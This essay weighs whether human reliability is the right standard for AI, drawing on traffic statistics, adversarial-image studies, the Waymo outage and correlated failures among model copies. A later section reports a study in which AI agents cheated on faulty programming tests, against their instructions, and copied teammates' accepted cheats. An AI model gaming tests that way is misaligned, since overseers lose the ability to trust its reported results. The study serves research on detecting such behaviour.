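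Human errors on the road rarely kill. The United States had about 36,640 traffic deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Potter reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

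Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, used such figures to argue against trusting average performance. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and one death occurs per 100 million miles, only one decision in ten billion is fatal. Redwood's filtered text generator, which Vance credits with 99.997% reliability, failed about 300,000 times as often. Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, made a similar estimate for McDonald's staff. The chain serves 70 million people a day, and Vance guessed that staff racially abuse about ten customers a year, or one in every 2.5 billion served.

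Vance used this gap to explain why self-driving cars were making so little progress in 2022. Waymo's record since then has made that part of the argument outdated, but Vance also warned that commercial engineering might produce AI systems that are almost always safe and still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

Commenters on *Humans are very reliable agents* mostly dispute what Vance's figure of ten billion measures. One pointed out that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most wrong decisions with a later one. Vance's estimate depends on that guessed number, and with one potentially fatal decision per mile, the failure rate would be one in 100 million. Another commenter recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it.

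Ivan Vendrov objected to comparing a classifier's accuracy with a driver's ability to avoid disaster. A driver who sees something puzzling ahead can slow down, while a classifier in a standard test has to give an answer. He thought existing networks could become far more reliable at reading digits if they could decline to classify the most confusing 0.2% of them. A skeptical reader accepted this for digits but doubted it would be as easy for complicated tasks.

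Other commenters gave much of the credit for Vance's figures to people's surroundings. Road and vehicle engineers have spent a century making errors less deadly, surgery used to kill far more patients, and institutions catch mistakes before they do harm. People have also designed jobs around human mistakes. The figures therefore describe people together with their safeguards. A fair comparison would include the AI system's safeguards too, and would allow that barriers designed for human mistakes may miss a machine's.

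### Which human

The average death rate for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. One commenter argued that a self-driving car should have to match a rested driver who is paying attention. Douglas Knight replied that the relevant standard is the average of the drivers the cars replace. A taxi driver is probably sober, but cheaper taxis might also attract people who would otherwise drive home drunk.

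Whether a self-driving car that meets the human standard saves lives can depend on which drivers set that standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that impaired drivers cover 3% of all miles and account for a third of the deaths. If the overall rate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate is 12.2 for impaired drivers and 0.76 for everyone else. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.90 is then safer than the average driver but about 19% more dangerous than an unimpaired one. It saves lives only if impaired drivers would have driven more than about 1.3% of the miles it takes over.

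In work that requires a license, such as surgery, AI is naturally compared with a qualified professional. Many uses of AI have no such comparison because no person has ever worked at their scale, which can reach billions of questions a day.

### An attacker who can practice

People also misjudge altered pictures. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each. Some pictures were altered to make image networks misclassify them. In the group telling cats from dogs, 29 of 35 were less accurate on these pictures than on unaltered ones. To check that the changes didn't merely degrade the picture, the researchers also added them upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the changes the right way up.

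The changes also pushed people toward the researchers' chosen wrong answer when neither permitted answer was correct. For example, a participant might have to call an airplane a cat or a dog. The same kinds of changes had a 57% to 89% success rate in fooling two networks that had not been used to design them.

The changes generally didn't mislead people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may be more robust when they have time to look, or may be just as vulnerable to changes that nobody knows how to find, since researchers can't examine a brain as they can a network. Veerabadran and colleagues also found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), that changes made to fool networks bias people's choices. Members of Bartoldson's team misjudged many of the altered pictures that had fooled their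 best network.

These experiments show that human perception has weaknesses of the same general kind, but they don't show that people are as easy to attack. An attacker who has a copy of a model can practice on it in private. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include one that works, and if that attack is repeatable, it will work on every other copy with the same safeguards. A swindler whose trick works on one person in 1,000 has to approach about 1,000 people, any of whom may call the police, and fooling one of them doesn't guarantee fooling the next.

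The difference between people's and models' vulnerability to attack is smaller in practice than in principle. Some frauds work on many people, and a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can watch for repeated attempts and block them. But the developer can't do this once attackers have the model's parameters, so a human failure rate measured without any attacker is a poor standard for such a model.

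### A thousand drivers and a thousand copies

Suppose that 1,000 drivers each make a serious error once in 1,000 days, independently of one another. Now replace them with 1,000 copies of one driving program that all fail together, on one day in 1,000. The average number of errors is the same, but their timing is very different:

| | Independent drivers | Copies with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
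| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any error | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than ten errors | about one in 100 million | one in 1,000 |

The copies are far more dangerous than the drivers if the city can deal with ten errors in a day but not with 1,000, even though the copies look better nearly every day. Comparing average error rates can't reveal this, for the same reason that an expected loss can't distinguish many small losses from one disaster.

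Real fleets lie between these extremes. If each of $n$ drivers errs with probability $p$ on a given day, and any two drivers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the daily total is

$$n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. A correlation too weak to notice between two cars can account for most of the risk in a large fleet. If each car's daily chance of error, $p$, is one in 1,000, a fleet of 100,000 averages 100 errors a day. The standard deviation is 10 if the errors are independent, but 316 if the correlation is 0.01.

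Human errors aren't independent either, since everyone on a night shift is tired at 3 a.m. But by HEART's figures, the worst hour of the day would raise the 1,000 drivers' average from one error a day to at most 2.4, and even unfamiliar conditions would raise it only to 17. People differ in experience and caution, so a situation that causes one driver to make an error usually doesn't cause all of them to make one.

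The San Francisco power failure of December 2025 shows how a shared dependence can stop many cars at once, because all of Waymo's cars relied on the same remote staff for confirmation at dark traffic signals. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. A backlog of confirmation requests began to build at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

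A queue can turn a small overload into a large failure. If a team can answer 20 requests a minute from driverless cars that need help, and 19 arrive, delays stay manageable. If 22 arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute, and after an hour 120 cars are waiting. A human taxi driver may also hesitate at a traffic light that has lost power, but doesn't have to wait for the same small team as every other driver.

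Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. Not all of them happened at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this looks like a count of stops because it is hard to reconcile with 829 cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure.

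The stalled cars also got in one another's way. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause similar jams in an earthquake, flood or fire.

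Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has no power. These changes address power outages as a common cause of failure, but not flooding. In November 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

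### Errors that spread

The cars in the power failure shared a bottleneck, but AI agents that work together can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test. They could pass the test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade, but they could also submit honest work that failed it or report the fault.

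When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a test of single agents would have badly underestimated how often the team would cheat.

Suppose one agent has a 7% chance of cheating and three others later do similar work. If their choices were independent, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 cases. If each of the other three sees the first cheat accepted and follows it 94% of the time, all four would cheat in almost 6% of cases. Agreement among several copies may therefore be weak evidence that their work is sound, although this simple calculation combines separate results from Vaid's experiments.

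Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

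Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256 and planted one cheater in each network. The share of the other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted, so contagion is not inevitable. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in real work. People also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. Vaid didn't test people on the same tasks, so the experiments don't show whether AI agents are more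 suggestible than human colleagues.

### How much one system controls

Whether the human standard is good enough also depends on how much harm one failure can do. A driver's worst mistake may kill several people, and a pilot's several hundred. If a chatbot that receives five billion queries a day failed as rarely as Vance's drivers, once in ten billion decisions, it would still fail every other day. That rate might be tolerable if each failure did as much harm as a car crash, but it would be far too high if each were a catastrophe that society might accept once a century.

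Gwern objected to Vance that a crash kills the passengers whether or not the pilot intended it. Vance replied that murder is analogous to misalignment rather than error, and that it is extremely rare among pilots, with eight recorded suicides on commercial flights in 50 years. Over roughly a billion flights, that is about one per 125 million flights.

This is about as close as human work comes to a measured rate of malign failure, but it doesn't apply to a model with many copies. Each of those pilots controlled one aircraft, and the others kept flying safely. A low rate of malice among many people is reassuring because their intentions are largely independent. Copies of a model are likely to share whatever goal it has, so if a single malign model flew every aircraft, having many aircraft would offer no protection.

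Institutions already treat people differently according to their power. They supervise people, divide responsibilities among them and require a second person's approval for some decisions. An AI system that takes over the work of many people removes some of these divisions unless its developers rebuild them.

### "Safer than a human" as a threshold

For self-driving cars, the case for accepting the human standard is strong. Delaying them leaves the driving to people, who kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads. If cars that were only 10% safer than the average driver took over a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared policies over several decades and found that introducing such cars early generally saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early use also gives developers experience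 that helps them improve the cars.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that people wanted self-driving cars to be considerably safer than human drivers before they would accept them. This demand can lead to more deaths if it delays cars that are already safer than human drivers, but it isn't necessarily irrational. A careful driver may be no safer in a car that only beats an average that includes drunk drivers, and a passenger can't reduce the risk by driving carefully.

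Robotaxi failures also affect people who never chose to ride in one. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco officials objected that firefighters and police had to move disabled robotaxis, and that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo apologized but declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car. Crash rates per mile, on which Waymo does much better than human drivers, don't measure these problems. A city could accept the human standard for crashes and still require a company to show that its cars won't all block the streets at once in an earthquake.

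The argument for early deployment depends on being able to learn from failures. A bad crash is terrible for the people in it, but it leaves time to repair the software and withdraw the cars. Driving is therefore close to Christiano's low-stakes case, as long as the cars fail separately. An AI system whose first serious failure could do irreversible damage offers no such opportunity, even if its average record until then is better than any person's.
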